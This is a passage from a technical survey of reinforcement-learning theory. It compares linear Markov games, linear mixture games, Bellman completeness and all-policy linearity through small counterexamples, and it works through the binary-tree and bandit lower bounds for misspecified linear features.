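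Two results suggest that the extra $\sqrt d$ is not inherent to games. Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, removed it for zero-sum games when the learner has a fixed dataset that covers every direction of feature space. They too compare the estimate with the fixed function $V^*$. For learners that explore, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Two-Player Mixture Markov Games*, discuss two algorithms for general function classes with regret of order $H\sqrt{dK\log N}$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class and $N$ its size. For linear functions, $\log N$ is itself of order $d$, so the regret grows as $d$ instead of $d^{3/2}$. But both algorithms must solve a constrained optimisation problem that is intractable even in the linear case.

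### Low rank and linear mixture games

The assumption limits the rank of the matrix of transition probabilities at each step to at most $d$. This matrix has a row for each $(s,a,b)$ and a column for each next state. Under the assumption, it is the product of a matrix with $d$ columns, whose rows are the feature vectors, and a matrix with $d$ rows, whose columns are the vectors $m_h(s')$.

Simple games can violate this badly. Suppose the players' joint choice moves a token one square left or right on a track of 1,000 squares. Every square is the certain outcome of some move, so the matrix has rank 1,000 and $d$ must be at least 1,000. Adding a little randomness to the movement does not lower the rank.

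The learner must know the features, so low rank alone is not enough. In the table with 10 states and 90 combinations, the matrix has only 10 columns, so its rank is at most 10. The ten transition probabilities of each combination, together with its reward, would make a perfect feature vector with $d = 11$. But the learner must estimate these numbers, so without further knowledge it needs 90 indicator features.

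Linear mixture games avoid the rank limit by using different features. Chen and colleagues assume that

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^d \theta_{h,i}\, \phi_i(s' \mid s,a,b),$$

where the known functions $\phi_i$ also depend on the next state, and the only unknowns are the $d$ numbers $\theta_{h,i}$. If each $\phi_i$ is itself a transition model, the game is an unknown blend of $d$ known simulators. Neither class contains the other. For a mixture game that is not linear, Chen and colleagues use the integers as states and let the state rise by a Poisson-distributed amount with mean $a+b$. A state is never followed by a smaller one, so the distributions from different starting states are linearly independent and the matrix has infinite rank. In the other direction, a linear game may have arbitrary unknown distributions in $m_h$, which no finite list of known models can reproduce. Even for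 tables the count differs, because a mixture game needs a feature for each $(s,a,b,s')$, or 900 in place of 90.

In a linear mixture game, the expected next value is $\langle \phi_V(s,a,b), \theta_h\rangle$, where $\phi_V(s,a,b) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s')$. It is linear in the unknown $\theta_h$, but the features $\phi_V$ depend on $V$. The $Q$-functions of different policies therefore do not share one fixed feature map, so linear mixture games are not a special case of games with linear value functions.

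The structure has a statistical advantage because the same $\theta_h$ applies to every $V$. The learner can pair each observation with the value estimate it held at the time and never has to recompute old targets. The noise is then independent of the estimate, and Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-UCRL, uses an approximate CCE without rounding. It also weights observations by their variance, and its regret is of order $dH\sqrt T$, which matches the lower bound.

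The drawback is that each $\phi_V$ is a sum over all next states, which He and colleagues note can be slow or even intractable to compute for general models. For mixture games, Li and colleagues replace the $d$ features with a kernel, which allows infinitely many features, but they too assume that the learner can evaluate such sums efficiently.

| Setting, with online exploration | Best regret of an efficient algorithm | Lower bound |
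|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | $dH\sqrt T$ for large $T$ (He and colleagues) | $dH\sqrt T$ |
| Linear zero-sum game | $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ (Xie and colleagues) | $dH\sqrt T$ |
| Linear mixture zero-sum game | $dH\sqrt T$, if the sums over next states are cheap (Chen and colleagues) | $dH\sqrt T$ |

### How much of the assumption the algorithms use

Linear transitions make the backup of every bounded function linear, which is more than the algorithms need. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* notes that the proof for LSVI-UCB requires linear backups only for the functions the algorithm can produce, which have the form of a maximum over actions of a linear function plus a bonus. The regression step of OMNI-VI likewise uses only the backups of its own estimates $\overline V_{h+1}$ and $\underline V_{h+1}$. If some other property of a game made these backups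 linear, the rest of the argument would still hold.

A slightly stronger condition does imply linear transitions. If an MDP has finitely many states, each state has two actions with different features, and for every policy the backup of every linear $Q$-function is linear, then the transition probabilities must be linear in $\phi$. For any state $x$, some linear $Q$ gives different values to two actions at $x$. If two policies agree everywhere except at $x$, where one chooses the first action and the other chooses the second, their backups of $Q$ differ by $P_h(x \mid s,a)$ times the difference between the two values. Both backups are linear, so $P_h(x \mid s,a)$ is linear too. This argument requires the condition for arbitrary policies and arbitrary linear $Q$-functions, whereas a learning algorithm uses only particular ones.

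Xie and colleagues called linear rewards and transitions a "*strictly* stronger assumption" than linear value functions and thought it "likely" that efficient algorithms need the stronger assumption. But their proof needs linear transitions only to make the backups of $\overline V_{h+1}$ and $\underline V_{h+1}$ linear. An efficient algorithm could therefore do without the assumption if a weaker condition makes those backups linear, or if the algorithm never regresses on them.

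## Small games with linear values but nonlinear transitions

Linear transitions make the backup of every bounded function linear. Without them, some bounded functions have nonlinear backups. Small games show which functions these are and when this matters for finding an equilibrium.

### The indicator argument

Suppose that at step $h$ the expected next value is linear in $\phi$ for every bounded function $V$ on the states, so that some weights $u_V$ satisfy

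$$\sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s') = \langle \phi(s,a,b), u_V \rangle \quad \text{for all } s,a,b.$$

Fix a state $x$ and let $V$ equal 1 at $x$ and 0 everywhere else. The expected value of $V$ at the next state is then $P_h(x \mid s,a,b)$, so this probability is linear in $\phi$, and its weights $u_V$ serve as the vector $m_h(x)$. In the game with the open and closed states, for example, taking $x$ to be the closed state gives the weights $(0,-1,1)$, which are $m(\text{closed})$. The reward is linear too, because it is the backup of $V = 0$. A game in which every backup is linear is therefore a linear Markov game.

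With a continuum of states, we use sets of states instead of single states. After dropping redundant features, we can pick $d$ triples $(s,a,b)$ with linearly independent feature vectors. The weights for a set $B$ are then linear combinations of the $d$ probabilities of landing in $B$ from these triples. The coefficients do not depend on $B$, so the weights form a vector of signed measures.

Let $\mathcal W_h$ be the set of functions $V$ whose expected next value at step $h$ is linear in $\phi$. This set is a linear space, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. With finitely many states, the transitions are linear exactly when $\mathcal W_h$ contains every function. Weaker assumptions put only some functions into $\mathcal W_h$. For an MDP with linear rewards, they say the following at every step:

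- Linear $Q^*$: the optimal value function $V^*_{h+1}$ lies in $\mathcal W_h$.
- All-policy linearity: $V^\pi_{h+1}$ lies in $\mathcal W_h$ for every policy $\pi$.
- Linear Bellman completeness: the function $s \mapsto \max_a \langle \phi(s,a), w\rangle$ lies in $\mathcal W_h$ for every weight vector $w$.

Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, define completeness this way and assume linear rewards separately. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, show that these two assumptions together are equivalent to requiring the whole backup, reward included, to be linear for every $w$. The backup at $w = 0$ is the reward, so the reward must be linear, and subtracting it from the backup leaves a linear expectation.

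Linear transitions imply completeness, but completeness does not imply linear transitions, although Yang and Wang (2019) stated in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* that the two are equivalent. The converse fails because the maxima of linear functions need not span all functions. One counterexample has two absorbing states, one action, a constant reward and a single feature that always equals 1. Every linear function is constant and so is its backup, so completeness holds. The transitions are not linear, because the two states have identical features but different next states.

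### Example 1: a fork with equal rewards

Consider an MDP with two steps. In state $s_1$, action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ and action $a_2$ leads to $s_3$, and neither pays anything. The states $s_2$ and $s_3$ each offer a single action $a_3$, which pays 1. The features are those of an example by Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*:

$$\phi(s_1,a_1) = \phi(s_1,a_2) = e_1, \qquad \phi(s_2,a_3) = e_2, \qquad \phi(s_3,a_3) = e_3,$$

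where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere.

Every policy earns 1, so $Q_1^\pi = \langle \phi, e_1\rangle$ and $Q_2^\pi = \langle \phi, e_2 + e_3\rangle$, and all-policy linearity holds. The transitions are not linear, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ have the same features but $a_1$ reaches $s_2$ with probability 1 and $a_2$ reaches it with probability 0. Here $\mathcal W_1$ consists of the functions with $V(s_2) = V(s_3)$. It contains every policy's value function, which equals 1 at both states.

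The linear function $\langle \phi, e_2 \rangle$ does not have this property. It equals 1 at $s_2$ and 0 at $s_3$, so its backup is 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$. No linear function fits both values, and the closest one is off by 1/2 on each. The MDP therefore violates linear Bellman completeness as well.

The example works only because the learner has nothing to decide in $s_2$ and $s_3$. Suppose two policies in an MDP with all-policy linearity agree everywhere except in state $x$ at step $h+1$. Their value functions at step $h+1$ differ only at $x$, by some $c$, so their $Q$-functions at step $h$ differ by $c \cdot P_h(x \mid s,a)$. Both $Q$-functions are linear, so $P_h(x \mid s,a)$ must be linear unless $c = 0$. All-policy linearity therefore allows nonlinear transitions only into states where the choice of action does not affect the value, whatever the policy does afterwards.

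The fork also shows that adding features can destroy completeness. If $s_2$ and $s_3$ shared the feature vector $e_2$, every linear function would take the same value at both, and completeness would hold. Splitting this feature into $e_2$ and $e_3$ breaks it. A richer feature map at step 2 adds linear functions, and completeness requires their maxima to lie in $\mathcal W_1$, which may not contain them. The value functions of policies do not depend on the features, so extra features never harm all-policy linearity. Ke and colleagues regard completeness's sensitivity to extra features as a practical drawback, because modern function approximators have billions of parameters and selecting the right features may be infeasible.

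Regression does little damage on the fork because it only averages the two targets. Errors grow in an example from Brantley and Kakade's lecture slides, *RL with Linear Features*. Each step has $m$ ordinary states and a hub. Action $a_1$ leads from any state to the next step's hub, and action $a_2$ keeps the learner in the same state. The features are $e_i$ for $a_1$ in ordinary state $i$, $e_{m+i}$ for $a_2$ in ordinary state $i$, and $(e_1 + \dots + e_m)/\sqrt m$ for both actions at the hub. Linearity then requires the hub's value to be $\sqrt m$ times the average value of $a_1$ in the ordinary states. The hub's rewards are chosen so that this holds for every policy.

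Let $m = 4$ and let the next hub have value $v$. The current hub gives a reward of $v$, so its value is $v + v = 2v$, as linearity requires. If the learner estimates the next hub's value as $c$, the backup assigns $c$ to $a_1$ in every ordinary state and $v + c$ to the hub, but a linear function would assign $2c$ to the hub. The backup is therefore linear only if $c = v$. A learner whose data come only from the ordinary states will predict $2c$ for the hub, so its error doubles at every step and is 1,024 times as large ten steps back. The rewards are not linear either, because $a_1$ gives 0 in every ordinary state, so a linear reward would be 0 at the hub, where the reward is $v$.

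### Which assumption implies which

The table shows whether the assumption in each row implies the one in each column, for MDPs with a given feature map.

| | Linear rewards and transitions | Linear Bellman completeness | All-policy linearity | Linear $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear rewards and transitions** | | yes | yes | yes |
| **Linear Bellman completeness** | no (fork with a shared feature) | | no (parallel chains) | yes |
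| **All-policy linearity** | no (fork) | no (fork) | | yes |
| **Linear $Q^*$** | no (fork) | no (fork) | no (fork with a bad action) | |

The positive entries have short proofs. Under linear transitions, $\mathcal W_h$ contains every function, which proves the top row. All-policy linearity includes the optimal policy, so it implies linear $Q^*$. Completeness also implies linear $Q^*$, by backward induction, because $Q_H^*$ is the reward at the last step and $Q_h^*$ is the backup of $Q_{h+1}^*$. Golowich and Moitra (2024) point this out in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*.

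**Completeness without linear transitions.** The fork with a shared feature is the smallest example, and Zanette and colleagues give one that grows with the horizon. A walker starts in the middle of a track and at each step moves one square left or right or stays put. Only a walker who has moved right at every step, or left at every step, collects a reward at the end. The first feature is 1 for a move right from the rightmost square the walker can have reached, the second is 1 for a move left from the leftmost, and every other choice has the zero feature vector. The backup of a function with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ has weights $(\max\{0,w_1\}, \max\{0,w_2\})$, plus the rewards at the last step. The transitions cannot be linear, because a zero feature vector would give every next state probability 0. Every policy also has linear values here, so completeness and all-policy linearity together do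 not imply linear transitions.

Completeness without linear transitions also occurs outside toy problems. Mhammedi and colleagues note that completeness covers the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control theory. In one dimension, the next state is $s + a$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the reward is quadratic, and the features are $(s^2, sa, a^2, 1)$. If a linear function has a negative weight on $a^2$, its maximum over $a$ has the form $Ks^2 + c$. The expected value of this maximum at the next state is $K(s+a)^2 + K\sigma^2 + c$, which is linear in the features. The transitions are not linear in the features, because the probability density of the next state is a bell curve centred at $s + a$, which no quadratic polynomial in $s$ and $a$ can reproduce.

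**Completeness without all-policy linearity.** Zanette and colleagues use two separate chains of states, A and B. Each state before the last has one action, with feature 1 and reward 0. In the last state of each chain, the learner chooses between an action with feature 0 and reward 0 and an action with feature 1 and reward 1. For any weight $w$, the last state has estimated value $\max\{0,w\}$ in both chains, so the backup is the same in both and completeness holds. But a policy that takes the reward-1 action in A and the reward-0 action in B has value 1 in A and 0 in B. Because the earlier states of the two chains have identical features, this policy's value is not linear in the features.

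Some policies do keep linear values under completeness. If $\pi_w$ chooses the action that maximises $\langle \phi(s,a), w\rangle$ and there are no ties, then

$$\lim_{t\to 0} \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{a'} \langle \phi(s',a'), w + tu\rangle - \max_{a'} \langle \phi(s',a'), w\rangle\Big] = \mathbb E\big[\langle \phi(s',\pi_w(s')), u\rangle\big].$$

Completeness makes the left side linear in $\phi(s,a)$ for every $t$, so the limit is also linear. The expected next value of any linear function $u$ under $\pi_w$ is therefore linear, and backward induction gives linear $Q$-functions for such policies. Ties need care because, with $w = 0$ in the two chains, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could choose different actions in A and B. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this by adding random noise to $w$, and proves that the resulting policies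 have linear $Q$-functions.

**All-policy linearity without completeness.** The fork already shows that this is possible, and one state per step is enough. In another chain by Zanette and colleagues, two actions with features $+1$ and $-1$ lead to the same next state, and all rewards are 0. Every policy has value 0, which is linear with weight 0. But a weight of 1 at the next step gives the next state value 1, so both actions should get value 1, while a linear function must give them opposite values.

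Linear $Q^*$ can hold while the other three assumptions all fail. Suppose $s_2$ in the fork has a second action that pays 0 and has its own feature $e_4$. The optimal policy ignores this action, so $Q^*$ stays linear. A policy that takes it is worth 0 after $a_1$ and 1 after $a_2$, so its $Q^\pi$ is not linear. The backup of $\langle \phi, e_2 \rangle$ is still not linear either.

Another condition replaces the maximum in the backup with the action chosen by a given policy. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, distinguish the two kinds of completeness. Evaluating a policy by regression needs closure under that policy's backup, while finding an optimal policy by value iteration needs closure under the maximum. Closure under the backups of all policies would generally force linear transitions,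 by the earlier argument with two policies that differ in a single state. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, require closure only for softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\langle \phi(s,a),\theta\rangle}$. They prove that this condition is strictly weaker than linear transitions and strictly stronger than linear values for the same policies. The earlier argument does not cover softmax policies, because changing $\theta$ generally changes the policy in many states at once.

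### Example 2: matching pennies behind a fork

Adding a min-player whose actions have no effect turns each of these MDPs into a zero-sum game, so every "no" in the table also holds for games. The positive entries also hold for games, with the minimax value replacing the maximum and pairs of policies replacing single policies. A min-player whose actions do have an effect adds a further difficulty.

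In Example 2, the max-player moves at step 1 to one of two states, called pennies and idle, and the min-player's action has no effect. In pennies, the max-player wins 1 if the two players' actions match and loses 1 if they do not. The reward is always 0 in idle and at step 1. The features are $e_1$ for every choice at step 1, $e_2$ for a match, $-e_2$ for a mismatch, and the zero vector for everything in idle. As in the fork, choices with the same feature vector lead to different states, so $\mathcal W_1$ contains exactly the functions with $V(\text{pennies}) = V(\text{idle})$.

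A linear function at step 2 with weight $w_2$ on $e_2$ makes pennies a matching pennies game with stakes $w_2$. This game has minimax value 0 for every $w_2$, and idle also has value 0. The minimax backup of every linear function is therefore 0 at step 1, which gives linear Bellman completeness. The equilibrium values are $Q_1^* = 0$ and $Q_2^* = \langle \phi, e_2 \rangle$.

Suppose the min-player shows heads in pennies with probability $q$. The max-player's best response earns $|2q - 1|$ there and 0 in idle, so $Q_1^{*,\nu}$ at step 1 is $|2q - 1|$ for the move to pennies and 0 for the move to idle. Both moves have the features $e_1$, so a linear function must give them the same value. $Q_1^{*,\nu}$ is therefore linear only when $q = 1/2$, the equilibrium strategy.

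### Checking for profitable deviations

In an MDP, a policy that earns $V^*$ is optimal, and a learner can estimate what a policy earns by playing it. In Example 2, suppose the max-player always moves to idle and the min-player would always show heads in pennies. This pair earns the equilibrium value, 0, but it is not an equilibrium. The max-player could earn 1 by moving to pennies, and the duality gap is 1.

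Playing the pair never reveals this, because play never reaches pennies. Regression on $\phi$ does not reveal it either. If all the data comes from moves to idle, the fitted best-response value is 0 for both moves. If a fraction $p$ comes from moves to pennies, the fitted value is $p$ for both, so when $p$ is small the learner can conclude that deviating gains almost nothing, although it gains 1.

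Linear equilibrium values are still useful for playing. If an estimate $\hat Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$ everywhere, then a player who uses the minimax strategies of $\hat Q$ loses at most $2H\varepsilon$ to a best response, because each step adds at most $2\varepsilon$. This player does not need best-response values. A policy that is nearly optimal from every state also has nearly linear best-response values, since they lie just above $Q^*$, which is linear. But a learner cannot assume that a policy is nearly optimal when it is trying to check that policy.

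OMNI-VI, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, also requires the backups of its upper and lower estimates to be linear, which completeness does not guarantee. After $n$ visits to pennies, the upper estimate there is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, apart from clipping and rounding. In idle it is 0, since the bonus vanishes when the features are zero. The upper estimates in the two states differ, so the backup of $\overline V_2$ is not linear. Mhammedi and colleagues describe the same obstacle in MDPs, where standard bonuses are not linear and completeness covers only linear functions.

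Assuming directly that $Q^{*,\nu}$ is linear for every min-player policy $\nu$ reimposes much of what linear transitions require. Suppose two policies $\nu$ and $\nu'$ differ only in state $x$ at step $h+1$. Their best-response values at that step differ only at $x$, so the difference between $Q_h^{*,\nu}$ and $Q_h^{*,\nu'}$ is a multiple of $P_h(x \mid s,a,b)$. If the min-player's strategy at $x$ affects the best-response value there, $P_h(x \mid s,a,b)$ must therefore be linear in $\phi$. This rules out the shared feature vector at step 1 in Example 2, because the min-player's strategy at pennies affects the best-response value there.

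## Nearly linear values: the binary-tree lower bound

Features seldom reproduce a value function exactly. A more realistic assumption allows a misspecification error $\delta$. In an MDP, it requires that for every policy $\pi$ and every step $h$, some weight vector $w_h^\pi$ satisfies

$$\big|Q_h^\pi(s,a) - \langle \phi(s,a), w_h^\pi\rangle\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

With $\delta = 0$ this is all-policy linearity. In 2019, Du and colleagues proved that a small $\delta$ is not enough for a learner to find a good policy from a feasible amount of data if $\delta$ is larger than about $\sqrt{H/d}$. Their example is simple enough that two other groups worked out within weeks how small $\delta$ has to be.

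### A tree with one rewarding leaf

The states form a full binary tree with $H$ levels. The learner starts at the root and moves to the left or right child at each step, reaching one of $2^{H-1}$ leaves after $H-1$ moves. One leaf has reward 1, and every other state has reward 0. For example, if the tree has three levels and the reward is at the third leaf from the left, the optimal policy goes right and then left.

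The learner knows the whole tree except which leaf has the reward, so it has to try the leaves one at a time. Every failed trial returns 0 regardless of which remaining leaf has the reward, so the learner loses nothing by fixing its order of trials in advance. If the reward is equally likely to be at any leaf, the probability of finding it is about the fraction of leaves tried. Succeeding with probability 0.9 therefore takes about $0.9 \cdot 2^{H-1}$ trajectories.

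A simulator does not help, because a query higher in the tree returns a reward of 0 and a next state the learner already knew. Accepting a policy within 1/2 of the optimum does not help either, because such a policy reaches the rewarding leaf at least half the time, so the learner could use it to identify the leaf.

This is unsurprising without features, since the amount of data a tabular method needs grows with the number of states. Du and colleagues contributed a feature map of moderate dimension that fits every policy's values in this tree.

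### Random features that fit every policy

The features rely on the fact that random unit vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In $D$ dimensions, the inner product of two such vectors is about $1/\sqrt D$ in size. If $D = 8 \ln n/\delta^2$, it exceeds $\delta$ in absolute value with probability at most $1/n^2$. Since $n$ random vectors form fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, with probability at least 1/2 no pair has an inner product above $\delta$ in absolute value. For fixed $\delta$, the number of nearly orthogonal vectors can therefore be exponential in $D$, whereas at most $D$ vectors can be exactly orthogonal.

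Give each state $s$ one such vector $p_s$, and let

$$\phi(s,\text{left}) = (p_s, 0), \qquad \phi(s,\text{right}) = (0, p_s),$$

so that $d = 2D$. Now take any policy $\pi$ and any level. Only one state $s^\dagger$ on this level lies on the path to the paying leaf, and only one action $a^\dagger$ continues along the path. Let $q = Q^\pi(s^\dagger,a^\dagger)$, which is the probability that $\pi$ makes all the remaining moves correctly. Every other state and action on this level has value 0, because the leaf is then out of reach. The weights $w = q\,\phi(s^\dagger,a^\dagger)$ give the following predictions:

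- At $(s^\dagger, a^\dagger)$ the prediction is $q$, which is exact.
- For the other action, at any state, the prediction is 0, which is also exact, because the two feature vectors have no nonzero coordinate in common.
- For $a^\dagger$ at another state $s$, the prediction is $q\langle p_{s^\dagger}, p_s\rangle$. It lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, and the true value is 0.

The error is at most $\delta$ for every policy and every position of the rewarding leaf. The features do not depend on this position, so they give the learner no information about it.

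The resulting theorem covers MDPs with two actions in which every policy's $Q$-function is within $\delta$ of linear. Any algorithm that returns a 1/2-optimal policy with probability 0.9 needs a number of trajectories of order

$$\min\big\{|S|,\ 2^H,\ \exp(d\delta^2/16)\big\},$$

even with known transitions. The last term is there because a smaller $d$ has room for fewer nearly orthogonal vectors and hence for a smaller tree.

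With $H = 30$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the tree has about 1.07 billion states, 537 million of them leaves. The random vectors need $D = 8 \cdot 30 \cdot \ln 2/0.01 \approx 16{,}636$ dimensions, so $d$ is about 33,300. A typical inner product in that many dimensions is 0.008, about a thirteenth of the permitted 0.1. The learner needs about 483 million trajectories. Adding one level to the tree would double that number but require only 1,109 more features. Halving $\delta$ would require four times as many features. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the last term of the bound is below 2, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

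Regression fails here because the error $\delta$ makes a trial at one leaf uninformative about the others. Suppose the learner tries a leaf and gets 0. If the values were exactly linear, this would rule out all weights that predict a nonzero value there. Since the fit may be off by $\delta$, it rules out only weights that predict more than $\delta$ in absolute value. The weights for every other leaf that could hold the reward predict less than $\delta$ in absolute value at the tried leaf, so each failed trial eliminates only one leaf.

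The features allow accurate prediction on average. Under uniformly random leaves, the function that is 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of one in 537 million. That would be good enough in supervised learning, where test data come from the same distribution as training data. Reinforcement learning needs accurate values in the states that good policies reach, and those states are not known in advance. Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this mismatch between distributions.

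### Accurate models and exact policies

The same lower bound applies to learning a model of the transitions instead of the values. Each state $s'$ below the root is reached from a single parent $s$ by a single action $a$, so let $m(s') = \phi(s,a)$. The product $\langle \phi(\cdot,\cdot), m(s')\rangle$ is then 1 for that parent and action and at most $\delta$ in absolute value for all others. The tree's transition probabilities are therefore within $\delta$ of linear ones, entry by entry, and so are its rewards.

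An entry-by-entry comparison is a weak test when there are many next states. If an action leads to one of a million states with equal probability, a model that assigns probability 0 to every state has an error of only one in a million in each entry. For a move from just above the leaves of the 30-level tree, the linear model assigns positive or negative numbers, averaging 0.006 in absolute value, to 268 million leaves that the move cannot reach. The absolute errors add up to about 1.7 million, although the true probabilities add up to 1.

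A Bellman backup sums over all next states, so what matters is the total error across them. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors, controls this total. If a linear model is within $\zeta$ of the truth in total variation, the expected value of a function $V$ with values between 0 and $H$ is off by at most about $\zeta H$. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* proves that LSVI-UCB tolerates errors of this kind. Du and colleagues point out the same contrast.

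Other methods search directly for a policy that chooses the action with the largest $\langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h\rangle$, without estimating values or a model. In the tree, an optimal policy has exactly this form with a single feature, equal to $+1$ for left and $-1$ for right. The policy goes left at every state on level $h$ if $\theta_h = 1$, and right if $\theta_h = -1$. One of these choices is correct for the state on the path to the rewarded leaf, and the other states on the level have value 0 under any policy. The learner has to find only one sign per level, but the $2^{H-1}$ combinations of signs all lead to different leaves, so it still has to try them one by one.

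This example relies on ties, since both actions are equally good at most states. Du and colleagues remove the ties by giving every leaf a reward. The root has value 1/2, each move left keeps the value, and each move right lowers it by $1/(2H)$. With three levels, the leaves have rewards 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, and left is the best action everywhere. They then raise the reward of one leaf to 1. If it is the third leaf, the best policy goes right at the root and left everywhere else. In general, the best policy goes left at all states on each level, except possibly one.

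A linear rule can treat one state differently from all the others if a hyperplane separates its feature vector from theirs. A sphere in $d$ dimensions contains a set of exponentially many points, each of which can be separated from the rest in this way, with a fixed margin $\Delta$ between the points and the hyperplane. The usual conditions for easy classification then all hold, since the optimal policy is exactly linear with a margin and each wrong action lowers the value by at least $1/(2H)$. Even so, finding a 1/4-optimal policy with probability 0.9 takes on the order of $\min\{2^H, 2^d\}$ trajectories. The learner knows the rewards of the ordinary leaves in advance, so visiting one shows only that it is not the raised leaf. Those rewards are at most 1/2, so a 1/4-optimal policy has to reach the raised leaf.

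The second theorem concerns a different kind of linearity, that of the optimal policy, and involves no approximation error, so it is not a weaker version of the first. A linear $Q^*$ determines a linear optimal policy, but a linear policy does not determine the values of states, so a learner cannot use the value of one leaf to predict that of another. The difficulty also depends on the learner having to find the policy by trial and error. With a single step, the problem is ordinary linear classification, and with expert demonstrations it is $H$ such problems in a row. Both cases take only polynomially many samples.

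### The tree as a one-step problem

The tree's depth matters only because it creates many leaves from two actions per step. The learner knows how to reach each leaf, so it can choose among them directly. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) describes the problem as a search for a needle in a haystack, that is, a one-step bandit problem with exponentially many actions whose rewards are nearly linear in known features. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) reaches the same conclusion and measures how the difficulty depends on the accuracy the learner wants.

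Suppose the rewards are within $\delta$ of linear and the learner wants an action within $\varepsilon > \delta$ of the best. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some features and a large enough number of actions, it needs at least

$$\tfrac12 \exp\!\Big(\frac{d-1}{8}\,\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

queries. Only the ratio of the two errors matters. With $d = 1{,}000$ and a target of $\varepsilon = 2\delta$, the bound is about 18 trillion queries. With a target of $\varepsilon = \delta\sqrt d$, the exponent is about 1/8 and the bound is trivial.

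At that second target, learning is in fact easy. The method queries a small set of actions and fits a linear function to the results. Write $\phi_i$ for the features of action $i$, and choose weights $\rho_i$ that add up to 1. Let

$$G = \sum_i \rho_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad \hat w = G^{-1}\sum_i \rho_i \phi_i r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of action $i$. A theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960 guarantees that some choice of weights makes $\phi_j^\top G^{-1}\phi_j$ at most $d$ for every action $j$, including those with weight 0. If $2d$ is good enough, at most $4d\log\log d + 16$ actions need a positive weight, and the learner queries only those.

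If $r_i = \langle \phi_i, w\rangle + \Delta_i$ with $|\Delta_i| \le \delta$, then the fitted prediction for any action $j$ differs from the linear one by

$$\big|\langle \phi_j, \hat w - w\rangle\big| = \Big|\sum_i \rho_i \Delta_i\, \phi_j^\top G^{-1}\phi_i\Big| \le \delta\sqrt{\sum_i \rho_i \big(\phi_j^\top G^{-1}\phi_i\big)^2} = \delta\sqrt{\phi_j^\top G^{-1}\phi_j} \le \delta\sqrt{2d}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2d}$ covers the worst case, in which the errors at the queried actions all push the prediction for $j$ in the same direction. The fitted function is therefore within $\delta(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of every true reward, and the action with the highest prediction has a reward within $2\delta(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best. These bounds don't depend on the number of actions. Noise in the rewards adds only a similar term, which the learner can reduce by averaging repeated queries.

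Van Roy and Dong get a similar guarantee with a different method. Their learner always chooses the action whose predicted reward varies most across the weights that fit the data so far. After roughly $3d\log(1 + 1/(d\delta^2))$ trials, the predictions no longer differ much for any action. This count comes from the eluder dimension, which measures the longest sequence of actions in which no action's reward is determined by the earlier ones.

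### Why both results hold

The two bounds apply at different sizes of $\delta\sqrt d$. The table shows what they give for a one-step problem whose actions are the 537 million leaves, with $d = 33{,}272$ and a target accuracy of 1/2.

| Misspecification $\delta$ | $\delta\sqrt d$ | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | at least 483 million in the worst case |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | neither bound is informative |
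| 0.0009 | 0.16 | about 312,000 always suffice |

At $\delta = 0.1$, the guarantee $2\delta(1+\sqrt{2d})$ is about 52. It holds for the tree but is useless there, because the learner's total reward is at most 1.

Van Roy and Dong explain the difference by how much information the features carry about the rewards. Random features reach an error of 0.1 wherever the rewarding leaf is, so that accuracy is no evidence that the features are related to the rewards. The same features cannot reach an error of 0.0009 for every position. If 33,272 features did so for all 537 million positions, the learner would find the leaf with 312,000 queries, which is impossible without information about the leaf's position. Features this accurate must therefore fit some positions and not others, which gives the learner information about where the leaf is.

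Du and colleagues argue that their theorem doesn't describe a pathological case, since nearly any random feature map makes the tree hard. They also note that modern neural networks have so many features that $d$ is much larger than $H$, and the bound applies even when the approximation error is small. Both points are correct, but random features are uninformative by design, and adding features without greatly reducing the error makes the representation less informative in the sense of Van Roy and Dong. Neither theorem shows how often learned features behave like random ones, which is an empirical question.

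Individual feature maps can also be much easier than the worst case. If the only feature is the constant 1, all rewards lie within $\delta$ of the same number, and one query predicts every reward to within $2\delta$. For a general feature map and a budget of $q$ queries, Lattimore and colleagues choose the $q$ actions that best represent the rest and define $\lambda_q$ as the largest ratio between a linear function's maximum absolute value over all actions and its maximum absolute value over the chosen ones. The best possible error in estimating all rewards lies roughly between $\delta(1+\lambda_q)$ and $\delta(1+2\lambda_q)$.

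### Many steps with a simulator

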